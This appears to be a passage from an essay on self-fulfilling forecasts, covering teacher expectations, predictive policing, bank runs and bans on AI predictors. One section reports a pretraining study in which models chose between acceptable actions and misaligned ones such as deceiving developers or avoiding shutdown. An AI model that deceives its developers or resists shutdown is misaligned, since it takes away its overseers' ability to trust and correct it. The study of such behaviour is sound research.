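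In a 1960s experiment, researchers told teachers that a test had identified children who were about to make unusual intellectual progress. The researchers had actually picked about 20 percent of the children at random. Eight months later, those children had gained more on an IQ test than the others. Later research suggests that people often overstate effects of this kind, but suppose the gain was real. It would have been good for the chosen children, but it would also have convinced the teachers that a meaningless test worked. They might then have kept using the test, at the expense of children it did not pick.

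King and Mertens also imagine two police captains who receive crime forecasts that a software error has made random. One sends extra officers to the predicted areas, where they record more crime, so the forecasts appear to be right. If analysts feed these distorted figures back into the software, its forecasts will lead the captain to send even more officers to the same places. The other captain uses the forecasts only to share out the hardest patrols, without changing the number of officers anywhere, and soon notices that the forecasts are useless.

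This objection is weaker against a calm forecast for a bank than against an alarming one. If the bank stays open, people can still find out whether its borrowers repay their loans, whereas a run destroys that evidence. But the bank's survival does not show whether depositors needed the reassurance. Finding that out would require comparing the bank with similar banks that had no forecast. King and Mertens note that controlled studies can expose self-fulfilling forecasts but are often impractical when people need to act quickly. A counterfactual oracle's hidden answers would routinely provide such a comparison.

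King and Mertens also argue that if everyone knows someone made a forecast to bring about its outcome, the forecast no longer works as a genuine prediction and has become a way of shaping events. An official who picks the 2 percent forecast from the list should then present it as a decision and answer for it.

The announcement can still work if the official is open about this. In the experiments by Fehr and colleagues, people followed a public signal even though they knew it did not affect payoffs. A depositor needs a reason to expect that others will stay, and an openly chosen announcement can provide one. It would be less persuasive if depositors suspected the official was hiding bad loans.

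### Training text that describes well-behaved AI

Some self-fulfilling statements may be about AI systems themselves. Language models learn from text that includes many stories and warnings about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, and some researchers worry that models learn to do the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch on different text, using models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

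The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, that described AI systems behaving either badly or well in difficult situations. Each model answered questions that offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The questions came in two sets, and the synthetic documents covered the situations in only one of them.

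| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples reduced misaligned choices much more than removing discussion of AI did, and the improvement extended to situations that the documents did not cover. The improvement also lasted through further training to make the models helpful and safe. After that training, and with an instruction to behave that way, the model with good examples made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the examples also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

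The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. They made no difference in situations that the documents did not cover. After the further training, the model that had seen them also made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. But bad examples did have a lasting effect in some versions of the experiment that added them later in training.

These results are good evidence that training text can change which answer a small model picks in a two-option question, but they leave open how a more capable model would behave over a long task. Good examples also did not prevent a known problem in which training on narrowly harmful data makes models misbehave more generally.

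The mechanism also differs from that of a bank run. Depositors react to a forecast because of what they expect other depositors to do, whereas a model changes because training adjusts it to imitate the text. Still, developers face a similar choice, because no training text is clearly neutral. A rule against using potentially self-fulfilling descriptions would have given up the fall from 45 to 9 percent, and the ordinary text would still have influenced the model.

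### Whether a ban loses the outcome or moves the choice

If a law forbids AI predictors to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts, society may still get the better outcome, because someone else may be able to bring it about. For example, a government can prevent a bank run by guaranteeing deposits, and it has legal authority and answers to voters. Where such an institution exists and acts in time, the ban mainly moves the choice to people with more right to make it.

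Institutions can act too late. The guarantee for Silicon Valley Bank's depositors came only after the bank had closed. Other good outcomes have no institution to bring them about. In Slobodyan's poverty trap, people do not believe the government when it promises prosperity, though they might believe a forecaster with a good record. Investors in a startup have nobody to coordinate them. In the economies Pietra studied, a government probably could not identify a beneficial sunspot equilibrium without a predictor's help.

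A ban can also give up a better outcome. If a vulnerable bank has a 50 percent chance of failing without a forecast, a ban stops the predictor from lowering that chance to 2 percent. Less careful forecasters may still publish something alarming. But a ban protects people from a predictor that would have chosen 99 percent, and from a single error by a widely trusted system, which could affect many banks at once.

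Officials lose little if a predictor is forbidden to publish a forecast of its own choosing but can still tell them that several forecasts would come true if published. They lose much more if it can describe only outcomes that fundamentals explain. For example, a central bank considering whether to promise to buy a government's bonds needs to know whether fear alone is keeping interest rates high, and a predictor that cannot mention self-fulfilling outcomes could not help it find out.
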